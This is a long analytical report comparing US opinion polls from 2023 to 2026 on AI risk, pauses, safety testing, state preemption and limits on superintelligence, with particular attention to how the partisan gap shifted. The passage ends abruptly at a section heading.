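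AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development without proposing any remedy. Sixty-four percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Labow reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said "too fast". That 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points and is 8 points wider than Politico's gap on a pause, though chance could still explain the 8-point difference. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development*, written for the news site Semafor, that half of voters in another poll said AI was moving too fast.

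A Republican who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a government limit. ABC's survey measured views on regulation more directly. Two-thirds of Americans said that the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, including 80 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of independents and 54 percent of Republicans. These figures come from the full report, which the New Jersey station WOND Radio (2026) carried under the same title.

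The 26-point gap on that question is wider than every gap on danger except the one on inequality. But the question involves finding fault with a government that Trump runs, which Democrats are much readier to do than Republicans. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a 5-point gap in August on whether AI should face strict regulation, with 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans in favor.

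Many Republicans wanted more AI regulation but still approved of how Trump was handling AI. In ABC's survey, 80 percent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved, as did 49 percent of other Republicans. MAGA supporters made up about six in ten Republicans, so about 68 percent of all Republicans approved. Since 54 percent wanted more regulation, at least one Republican in five must have held both views. A politician could therefore ask these voters to support stricter rules without asking them to turn against the president.

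### How the stated cost changed the answers

Large majorities supported safety measures when pollsters described the trade-off in general terms. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9 percent were opposed. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails, including 74 percent who thought it very important.

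Totals this lopsided leave little room for a party split. Even if Republicans were only a quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents and every opponent of safety standards were a Republican, at most 36 percent of Republicans would have been opposed. The true figure must be lower, since some Democrats and independents were surely opposed too. By comparison, 40 percent of Trump voters in Politico's poll chose continuing AI development over pausing it. However, "safety standards" are easy to support when nobody has said who would write them or what would happen to a company that failed to meet them.

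Quinnipiac also asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of AI innovation. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81 percent chose safety and 14 percent chose innovation. On a similar question in *Trump and AI*, 76 percent of likely voters said safety was their top priority for AI and 12 percent said innovation. Democrats chose safety by 80 to 10 percent and Republicans by 73 to 18. The 7-point party gap on safety could be due to chance.

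Politico's question about the United States falling behind produced a much closer result, with the cautious answer ahead by only 6 points, compared with 67 in the other poll. Different samples can't plausibly account for a gap that large, so most of it probably comes from the wording. "Innovation" is an abstract good that people can easily give up in a survey, while falling behind other countries is a loss and makes many people think of China.

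AP-NORC's results support the idea that competition with other countries divides the parties more than safety does. Fortune reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Republicans were more likely to give high priority to economic growth and competition with countries such as China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm.

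Hardly anyone would reject the goal of "keeping AI under human control," whatever they think about a pause. Nvidia's chief executive and Jacob Coxon could both endorse it. AP-NORC's respondents also rated each priority separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. A Republican who rated both human control and competition with China as very important could have taken either side on Politico's question.

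### Which party people trusted on AI

Voters had not settled on one party as better at handling AI. In ABC's survey, 26 percent trusted Democrats on the issue, 19 percent trusted Republicans, and 49 percent trusted neither. The two parties had been roughly level in April. The gap was smaller in AP-NORC's survey, where 23 percent chose Democrats, 21 percent chose Republicans, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job.

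Other pollsters disagreed about which party led on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge among voters, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), an Axios report of September 15. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage and found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI. Answers to questions about trust in a party also reflect how people feel about that party in general, and Republicans were polling badly that autumn. In ABC's survey, they trailed on almost every issue, including the economy and healthcare, and led only on crime.

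Most respondents disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 67 percent disapproved and 31 percent approved, and in ABC's, about two-thirds disapproved and 30 percent approved. Both figures were lower in *Trump and AI*, at 52 percent disapproving and 19 percent approving, because it let people say they were not sure, and 29 percent did. Among Republicans, 42 percent were unsure, slightly more than the 40 percent who approved. Many Republicans seem to have had no settled opinion of the president's AI policy in the days after he called extinction risk a hoax, and a survey that pressed them for an answer would mostly have recorded their opinion of Trump.

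### Random samples and opt-in panels

Politico's poll, which used volunteers, found 37 percent strongly worried about AI, compared with 38 percent in Quinnipiac's random sample and 33 percent in ABC's. These figures give no sign that people who volunteer for surveys are much more worried than the general public. This is a weak test, because differences in question wording could hide a gap of several points.

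The party gaps seem to have depended more on the questions than on how pollsters recruited people. YouGov's opt-in panel produced a wide gap on the seriousness of AI risks, while *Trump and AI*, which also used web panels, had a narrow one on safety. The ABC and AP-NORC polls, both with random samples, had gaps of 16 and 22 points on extinction and speed but similar answers from both parties on human control.

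*Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026) describes how YouGov prepared an opt-in sample in October for the University of Massachusetts Lowell. YouGov interviewed 1,045 people, matched them to a model of the electorate by gender, age, race and education, and kept the 1,000 best matches. The sample was then weighted by 2024 presidential vote and other traits, including region and home ownership. This corrects the balance between Trump and Harris voters, but not the differences between volunteers and other people who voted the same way.

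Random samples also need weighting, because most people who are invited or called don't take part. AP-NORC interviewed 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, a gap that probably overstates the Democratic lead in the population, so weighting has to correct it. The poll's margin of error of 2.9 points implies a design effect of about 1.9, so its 2,140 interviews carried about as much information as 1,140 equally weighted ones.

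By coincidence, CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults in May, the same number as Public First did for Politico. CBS News reported a margin of error of 2.7 points, while Politico reported 2.2. The two surveys were probably about equally precise, so a margin near 2.7 is a better estimate for Politico's poll too.

### Which of Politico's findings hold up

The table compares party gaps, in percentage points, on the danger and on the response. Politico's rows compare Harris voters with Trump voters, and the others compare Democrats with Republicans.

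| Answer | Survey | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The danger** | | | | |
| At least moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | Politico | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC News | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC News | 63 | 47 | 16 |
| Risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| **The response** | | | | |
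| Prioritize safety over innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| Pause development | Politico | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Government not regulating AI enough | WOND Radio | 80 | 54 | 26 |

Democrats are more worried or more cautious in every row, so the direction of Politico's party gaps is reliable. There is also good evidence for its finding that many people in both parties are worried. Nearly a quarter of Republicans told ABC that the risk of extinction was high, and Quinnipiac's total is hard to explain unless most Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. AP-NORC independently found that Republicans care more about competing with China.

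There is less support for the claim that the parties share a fear but disagree on the remedy. In Politico's poll, the partisan gap on a pause was 4 points wider than the gap on risk, a difference within sampling error. In the other surveys, the gaps on the response range from 7 to 26 points and overlap with those on the danger. Republicans and Democrats differ on both, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. A pollster could produce a wider gap on the response by asking whether Trump's government is doing enough, or a narrower one by asking about safety and innovation.

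Two of Politico's results have no counterpart in these surveys. The first is the even split between Trump voters and Harris voters among those who called extinction almost certain. This contrasts with the gaps that ABC and YouGov found on strong worry, though neither offered an answer as extreme. The second is the near-tie among Trump voters between pausing and continuing, a choice the other pollsters did not pose in the same form. Quinnipiac and CBS also offered a slowdown, which most Americans who wanted restraint preferred.

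## How the party gap changed from 2023 to summer 2026

Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans in every autumn 2026 survey that compared the parties, but in spring 2023 Republicans were more worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 4,415 adults from May 9 to 15, 2023, 61 percent said AI could threaten civilization. According to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*, 70 percent of 2020 Trump voters saw a threat to humanity, compared with 60 percent of Biden voters. Politico's September 2026 poll also found a 10-point gap, but with Democrats more worried.

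Chance can't explain the 20-point swing from a 10-point Republican lead to a 10-point Democratic one. If Ipsos reached about 1,300 voters for each candidate, as the 2020 vote count suggests, the margin of error is 3.6 points for its gap and about 6 points for the swing, or 8 if both pollsters weighted their data heavily.

The comparison is still only suggestive because the questions differed. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement about AI, while Public First asked how large the risk was. Some respondents agree with almost any statement in a poll. This is more common among people with less formal education, who made up a larger share of Trump's voters than of Biden's, so Ipsos's format may have raised the figure for Trump voters by a few points.

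The groups also contained different people, since Trump won some voters in 2024 whom he had not won in 2020, but this probably matters less. If a fifth of his 2024 voters were new to him and thought about AI as Biden's voters did in 2023, swapping them in would have lowered the 70 percent only to 68.

The change of president could matter more. People tend to be gloomier about the future when the other party governs, which could have affected Republicans' answers in May 2023, under Biden, and Democrats' answers in September 2026, under Trump. Some answers may therefore have changed for reasons that had little to do with AI.

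Commentators in 2023 treated the 10-point gap as agreement between the parties, much as Futurism did in 2026. *6 in 10 Americans think AI threatens human civilization*, an article on the website of Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster who founded The Blaze, urged a pause in AI research and argued that people across the political spectrum shared the concern. It wrongly described Biden's voters as everyone who had not voted for Trump.

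### Fear and regulation in 2023

A second 2023 poll found the parties closer together. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters from July 18 to 21. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 78 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. With about 350 people from each party, that 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the parties may have been level, or Republicans may have been well ahead.

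The institute commissioned the poll to launch its campaign for AI regulation. The poll's question was easy to agree with because "could eventually" covers any threat, however unlikely or far off.

In 2023, Trump voters were more afraid of AI than Biden voters but less keen on regulating it. Gizmodo also reports a Fox News poll from that May in which 70 percent of Trump voters and 82 percent of Biden voters wanted the federal government to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute poll, voters overall supported a federal agency for AI by more than three to one, but Republicans supported it by only two to one. Republicans were less supportive of regulation even when they saw at least as much danger as Democrats, so seeing less danger can't be the only reason for the party gap on regulation.

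### Questions repeated in the same words

Since April 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The wording has stayed the same, which removes one of the main problems with comparing Ipsos and Politico. In the first survey, of 20,810 adults, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Critics suspected that earlier questions in the survey, about superhuman AI and a proposed pause, had primed people to worry. YouGov ran a second poll that month without asking those questions first, and added the option to answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Ten percent chose that option, and 46 percent were again very or somewhat concerned.

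Concern about extinction then fell before partly recovering, while AI systems improved. The share of people concerned was 43 percent in November 2023, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and 36 percent at the end of 2024, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June.

These totals cover all adults, but they still allow some inference about the parties. Republicans make up roughly a third of YouGov's samples, so concern among them would have had to fall by about 30 points to lower the total by 10 points on its own. It is much more likely that some Democrats and independents also became less worried between 2023 and 2024.

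Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) reports that 53 percent of adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Seven months later, only 27 percent of voters in The Argument's poll, which asked a different question, thought extinction likely. Chance can't account for the difference, since Yahoo/YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, and no other survey suggests that fear halved over that winter.

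The Yahoo respondents may not have thought hard about their answers. Sixty-one percent called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent called it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24 percent must have called both likely, although the two predictions are hard to reconcile.

Wording can therefore move a total by 20 points or more. It usually affects the party gap much less, because a question that is easier to agree with draws more agreement from both parties. To turn a Republican lead into a Democratic one, a change in wording would have to move the parties in opposite directions or affect one much more than the other.

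### How the parties crossed over

The best long-term evidence on the parties comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organization that, like NORC, recruits its survey panel at random. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, it was 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

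Between 2023 and summer 2026, a 13-point Republican lead became a 1-point Democratic lead. Even if each survey had reached only 2,000 people from each party, the margin of error on this 14-point change would be about 4 points, so the change was almost certainly real.

Pew Research Center (2026) lists 52 percent of all adults as more concerned than excited in 2023, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. The total stayed nearly level because Republicans became less concerned while Democrats became more concerned. In 2021, 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, but Pew worded the question differently that year, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognizing speech.

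Trump returned to office between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, and Republicans may have grown more comfortable with AI once their party was overseeing it. In the Fox News poll of May 2023, 59 percent of Republicans lacked confidence that the government could regulate AI. When Pew asked a similar question in March 2025, 38 percent of Republicans distrusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 56 percent of Democrats. But two surveys almost two years apart can't show whether Republican concern fell before or after the inauguration.

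Age explains little of the change. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that from 2023 to 2025 concern rose from 42 to 47 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 61 to 56 percent among those 65 and older. Young adults lean Democratic and older ones lean Republican, so these shifts would narrow the party gap even if politics played no part, but both parties have many members of every age. If 20 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans are under 30, with similar differences among older adults, the shifts account for about 1 of the 14 points.

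Pew's question also covers much more than extinction, so the parties may have changed places on everyday worries such as scams or children's homework but not on extinction.

### From spring 2025 to summer 2026

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In 2025, 46 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats expected more harm. In 2026, 52 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats did. The party gap grew from 4 points to 7, but that 3-point change could easily be chance because its margin of error is at least 10 points.

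The share of independents expecting more harm rose far more, from 41 to 58 percent. Among all adults, it rose from 44 to 55 percent, while the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share of Republicans expecting more good also rose slightly, from 36 to 39 percent, so Republicans who formed an opinion seem to have split between expecting more harm and expecting more good. Among Democrats, the share expecting more good fell from 35 to 32 percent.

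In March 2026, the party gap was much wider for strong concern about AI than for concern overall. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the figures were 89 and 78 percent, a gap of 11 points.

The best test of short-term change is a pair of surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Annenberg interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, most of any change comes from people changing their answers rather than from differences in who was surveyed. The table gives the figures in percent.

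| Answer | Democrats, Feb.–March | Democrats, June–July | Republicans, Feb.–March | Republicans, June–July | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45 | 41 | 38 | 36 | 7, then 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 80 | 53 | 58 | 24, then 22 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57 | 69 | 39 | 54 | 18, then 15 |

All three gaps narrowed slightly, but the change in each has a margin of error of about 8 points. The parties moved in the same direction on every question. Opposition to data centers rose 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in about four months. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, so these surveys only show how the parties' broader views of AI changed.

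Comparing the Annenberg Public Policy Center's separate reports could suggest a convergence that did not happen, because the center changed how it sorted respondents into parties. In its first report on the winter survey, published in May, 47 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans expected a negative impact, a gap of 12 points. In August it sorted the same respondents differently, and the gap became 7 points. If the May report were compared with the summer figures, the gap would appear to fall from 12 points to 5, but most of that drop would come from the new sorting.

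From February 18 to March 1, 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Forty-six percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned, a gap of 9 points with a margin of error of about 6. Some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons rather than AI. Still, the gap was almost the same as in Politico's poll, and it appeared more than six months before Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. His September posts therefore probably did not create the party gap, though they may have widened it.

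Other researchers found almost no gap between the parties. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that 84 percent of Republicans, 85 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. In a national poll in April 2025, researchers found that 56 percent of respondents worried AI would threaten the future of humanity. They described apprehension about AI as fairly consistent across the parties, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

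Respondents to the Wisconsin question could choose "somewhat risky" with only mild worry, since the phrase could also describe cars or the stock market. Quinnipiac's results suggest that the parties look most alike on questions like this, which count mild and strong worry together.

### Liking AI and fearing it

In some polls, the public appears fairly content with AI. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports on a July 2026 HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters, in which 56 percent viewed AI favorably and 36 percent unfavorably. Seventy-two percent agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks.

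Fox News (2026) had found the opposite in April, when 54 percent of voters viewed AI unfavorably. Annenberg found little change in general opinion between winter and summer, so the difference probably comes from the two pollsters' methods rather than a sudden improvement in views of AI.

In the Fox News poll, 53 percent of Republicans viewed AI favorably, rising to 57 percent among those who identify with the MAGA movement. Sixty-one percent of Democrats viewed it unfavorably, so at most 39 percent viewed it favorably, at least 14 points below Republicans. In February, YouGov (2026) also found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust AI, although most people in both parties did not. In 2023, Democrats had been the more optimistic party, according to a review of polls by AI Impacts.

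People can like AI and still fear that it will cause extinction. If 56 percent of the public views AI favorably, as HarrisX found, and 63 percent of the same public sees at least a moderate risk of it destroying humanity, as Politico found, then at least 19 percent hold both views. Many people judge AI by the chatbot they use at work and judge the extinction risk by what they have heard about future systems.

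In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were worried about extinction, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Part of that difference comes from age, because young people were more worried and are also more likely to use AI. HarrisX's result is good evidence that many voters find AI useful, but weak evidence of how many fear extinction.

### How firmly voters hold these views

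Party gaps can change quickly when voters have not thought much about a subject, and voters gave AI low priority in The Argument's poll of May 29 to June 3, 2026. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that voters treat the danger as theoretical until they see effects in their own lives.

Jain compared this with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the court did it in 2022. In a small example for AI, voters in the same poll opposed banning automation in most industries but supported a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far.

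Annenberg's surveys also suggest that many views were unsettled. The correlation between people's answers in winter and summer was 0.64 on AI's overall impact and 0.55 on data centers, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others. Some of the instability comes from people picking a neighboring answer on a five-point scale without changing their minds. But opposition to data centers, a concrete and local issue, rose quickly in both parties, which fits Jain's argument and shows that an issue can become more pressing without dividing the parties further.

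### Converged, always agreed or changing places

The table brings together the party figures, in percent. The Gizmodo and Politico rows group people by presidential vote, and the others by party.

| Date | Answer | Source | Democrats or Biden/Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threats to humanity** | | | | | |
| May 2023 | AI could threaten humanity | Gizmodo | 60 | 70 | Republicans by 10 |
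| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the human race | AI Policy Institute | 75 | 78 | Republicans by 3 |
| Feb.–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov | 46 | 37 | Democrats by 9 |
| Sept. 2026 | At least moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | Politico | 70 | 60 | Democrats by 10 |
| **Repeated general questions** | | | | | |
| 2023 | More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 46 | 59 | Republicans by 13 |
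| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 51 | 50 | Democrats by 1 |
| April 2025 | More harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 50 | 46 | Democrats by 4 |
| March 2026 | More harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 59 | 52 | Democrats by 7 |
| Feb.–March 2026 | AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 45 | 38 | Democrats by 7 |
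| June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 41 | 36 | Democrats by 5 |

Majorities of both parties saw some threat to humanity in 2023 and again in 2026, but the parties differed in how many people were worried. Pew found a 13-point gap in 2023, and in March 2026 Quinnipiac found a 21-point gap in the share who were very concerned. Both gaps were well beyond what chance would explain.

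The parties converged between 2023 and June 2025, at least on Pew's question, but they do not seem to have stayed level. Democrats are more concerned than Republicans in most of the 2026 surveys, including YouGov's on the end of the human race and Fox News's on general opinion of AI. Democratic concern seems to have overtaken Republican concern around June 2025.

The best description of the shift in general views of AI is therefore that the parties changed places. They probably did so on extinction risk too, but the evidence is weaker because the 2023 and 2026 polls used different questions. The shift also seems to have slowed or stopped by 2026, since Annenberg found that the gap did not widen between winter and summer. A pollster could test the claim about extinction directly by repeating the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos question word for word.

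## Which rules have support in both parties

Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, and Trump voters split 44 to 40. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems and mandatory safety standards, which would let development continue under binding rules. The institute reported that 66 percent of Trump voters and 68 percent of Harris voters chose the standards, while 19 percent and 22 percent chose the ban.

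Respondents to the same poll also chose between the ban and no regulation at all. Trump voters favored the ban by 56 to 24 percent and Harris voters by 72 to 11. That 16-point gap in support is close to the 14-point gap on a pause in Politico's poll. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 37 percent of all Trump voters must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over safety standards. That is about two-thirds of the Trump voters who chose the ban over no regulation, and the share among Harris voters was similar.

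Much of the support for a ban was therefore opposition to leaving AI unregulated. Few voters would like the "no regulation" option in the June poll, which put all responsibility for illegal activity on the people who use AI. Much of the support for a pause in Politico's poll may also have been opposition to the alternative, although Politico's pollsters described that alternative more favorably, as continuing development for AI's benefits.

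The June poll's stated margin of error of 4.2 points implies a design effect of about 1.85. With 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, a gap between the parties must exceed about 9 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Safety testing before release

The parties agreed most closely on a bill that would require companies to test their most powerful systems before releasing them, partly to ensure that bad actors could not turn them into weapons. The question included the argument that the bill would slow innovation and give the government too much control. AIPI still found support from 72 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of independents. Opposition was no higher than 15 percent in any group.

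The parties differed slightly more on whether government testing should be mandatory. Respondents chose between letting companies volunteer their models for federal testing and requiring them to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Seventy percent of Democrats and 62 percent each of Republicans and independents preferred the required review.

Democrats may have been warier when a question mentioned the Trump administration. When one question described a formal safety review that White House officials were considering, 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans supported it. When another compared a formal review to the approval process for new drugs and attributed the idea only to "some officials", 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans were in favor. The format could also explain the 12-point difference among Democrats, because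 the second question offered light-touch oversight as the alternative, while the first asked people to support or oppose a single proposal.

Democrats were also less likely than Republicans to support letting government experts test models for national security risks (56 versus 65 percent). Democrats are usually more comfortable with regulation, so their lower support may reflect distrust of the government that would run the tests.

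Researchers outside the campaign for AI regulation have found similar support for oversight. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, of the research organization RAND, surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 adults, who very strongly favored monitoring AI. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for independent safety standards, which was higher than any of the June poll's figures on testing.

### State laws and federal preemption

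Few voters in either party wanted preemption, in which Congress would stop states from regulating AI. The table shows the percentage who chose each of three answers to a question in the June poll.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| States may regulate until Congress passes a federal law | 54 | 47 | 48 |
| States may set their own rules | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| States may not regulate AI | 16 | 20 | 11 |
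| Not sure | 11 | 13 | 18 |

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's own summary of the poll, combines the first two answers into a 70 percent majority for letting states keep some authority. But the first answer also allows a federal law to replace state rules eventually. Adding it to the third gives 66 percent who would accept federal control now or later, including 70 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of Republicans. Supporters and opponents of preemption could therefore both count the half of respondents who chose the first answer as being on their side.

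In a winter 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, Democrats preferred the federal government to state governments as the lead regulator of AI by 57 to 15 percent, Republicans by 48 to 15 and independents by 48 to 21. A third of all adults were unsure. The two surveys are compatible if many voters want national rules but don't want states blocked from regulating AI before those rules exist.

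Opponents of preemption paid for most of the polls with direct questions about it. One was the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has publicly warned against it. In June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that a plurality of Trump voters opposed the moratorium (44 to 23 percent, with a third unsure), as did a majority of Harris voters (65 to 14 percent).

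That November, the Institute for Family Studies and the polling firm YouGov asked again, and voters opposed preemption by 57 to 19 percent (*New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, 2025). The question was about adding preemption to a military spending bill (*Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*), so some respondents may have objected to that maneuver more than to preemption itself.

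More Republicans opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI rules when a poll mentioned children. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, led 77 organizations in urging Congress to reject the moratorium. In its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, Republicans opposed the moratorium by 50 to 31 percent. But 68 percent of them agreed that Congress should not prohibit state rules when the statement added that doing so could roll back online protections for kids and teens. The 18-point increase suggests many Republicans cared more about what state laws protect than about states' authority to pass them.

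The Institute for Family Studies also tested whether preemption would change votes. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, nationally and in six states. Each respondent read about one congressional candidate, whose party and position on AI were chosen at random, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

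Nationally, Republican-leaning voters were roughly neutral about candidates who supported preemption. They turned against Republican candidates who backed it in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but favored them in Democratic states. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the position affected people's answers, but voters often overstate how much one issue would change their vote. Preemption therefore seems to divide Republicans, even though 62 percent of all voters in the same survey thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes.

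### Limits on building superintelligence

In the June poll, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to agree that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control over them. AIPI reports agreement from 84 percent of Democrats, 83 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of independents.

Taken literally, the statement would halt superintelligence development until companies meet a condition nobody yet knows how to meet. Many respondents probably read it more loosely. At least 52 percent of Republicans and 48 percent of Democrats must have agreed with the statement and also preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI. The standards option included preventing AI from evading human control, so these respondents may have expected standards to solve the problem without a ban.

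A stricter condition had less support. Human Statement's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,004 likely voters for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause on advanced AI in 2023. Sixty-nine percent agreed that developing superintelligence should be illegal until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Nine percent disagreed and 24 percent were unsure.

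The published results do not split that answer by party. Republicans made up 37 percent of the sample, so even if everyone who disagreed were a Republican, only about a quarter of Republicans would have disagreed. The question appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", after respondents had read several arguments for controlling AI, which probably made agreement more likely.

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked a simpler question in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), an article on the technology site Tech.co, reports that 58 percent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The article gives no party figures for either question, so the 58 percent total doesn't show whether most Republicans were opposed.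 It is also unclear who paid for the survey.

The same firm surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute a year earlier. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. Heavy regulation was the most popular approach among Democrats and Republicans, while independents preferred rules like those for medicines. An immediate pause was not among the top three approaches in any of these groups.

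In these polls, between 58 and 82 percent of voters support limits on superintelligence. Support is highest for the statement whose only condition is that control come first. Voters seem more willing to support a rule that lets companies proceed once they meet a safety test than a complete ban on building. However, the wording may not explain the whole range, because the pollsters surveyed different people at different times.

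### Careful development and the race with China

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80 percent of registered voters wanted the country to prioritize careful AI development, and 19 percent preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm directed the survey of 1,001 people drawn at random from voter files (Fox News, 2025).

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that majorities of every major group chose careful development, but Republicans were more open to speed than Democrats. Neither account gives party percentages. Republicans, including independents who lean toward the party, made up 41 percent of the sample. Even if everyone who chose speed were a Republican, just over half of Republicans would have chosen care. If Republicans were twice as likely as everyone else to choose speed, about 72 percent of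 them would have chosen care.

"Careful" is a loaded word, since hardly anyone wants careless development. The question also mentioned China without saying that the United States would lose its lead by being careful. When Politico's pollsters presented falling behind as the tradeoff for safer AI, the cautious answer led by only 6 points.

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on another Fox News poll, from May 2026, in which 83 percent of Democrats, 82 percent of independents and 77 percent of Republicans wanted AI regulation to put the public interest ahead of innovation. That question did not mention foreign rivals. AIPI mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors before asking whether the government should review advanced models for serious risks or focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly. Seventy-four percent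 of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans chose the safety review.

Concern about China can also make voters want more rules. In the June poll, 72 percent of Republicans supported restricting exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries such as China and Russia, compared with 61 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of independents. Making AI companies protect their systems from foreign governments had the support of 71 percent of Republicans, 65 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of independents.

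Cooperation with other countries divides the parties more. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Independents split evenly. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a smaller partisan gap on shared international safety standards, which were supported by 55 percent of Democrats, 49 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of independents. That question compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, which probably made them more appealing. It also included a warning that China might keep developing AI without restrictions.

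### How sponsors shaped the results

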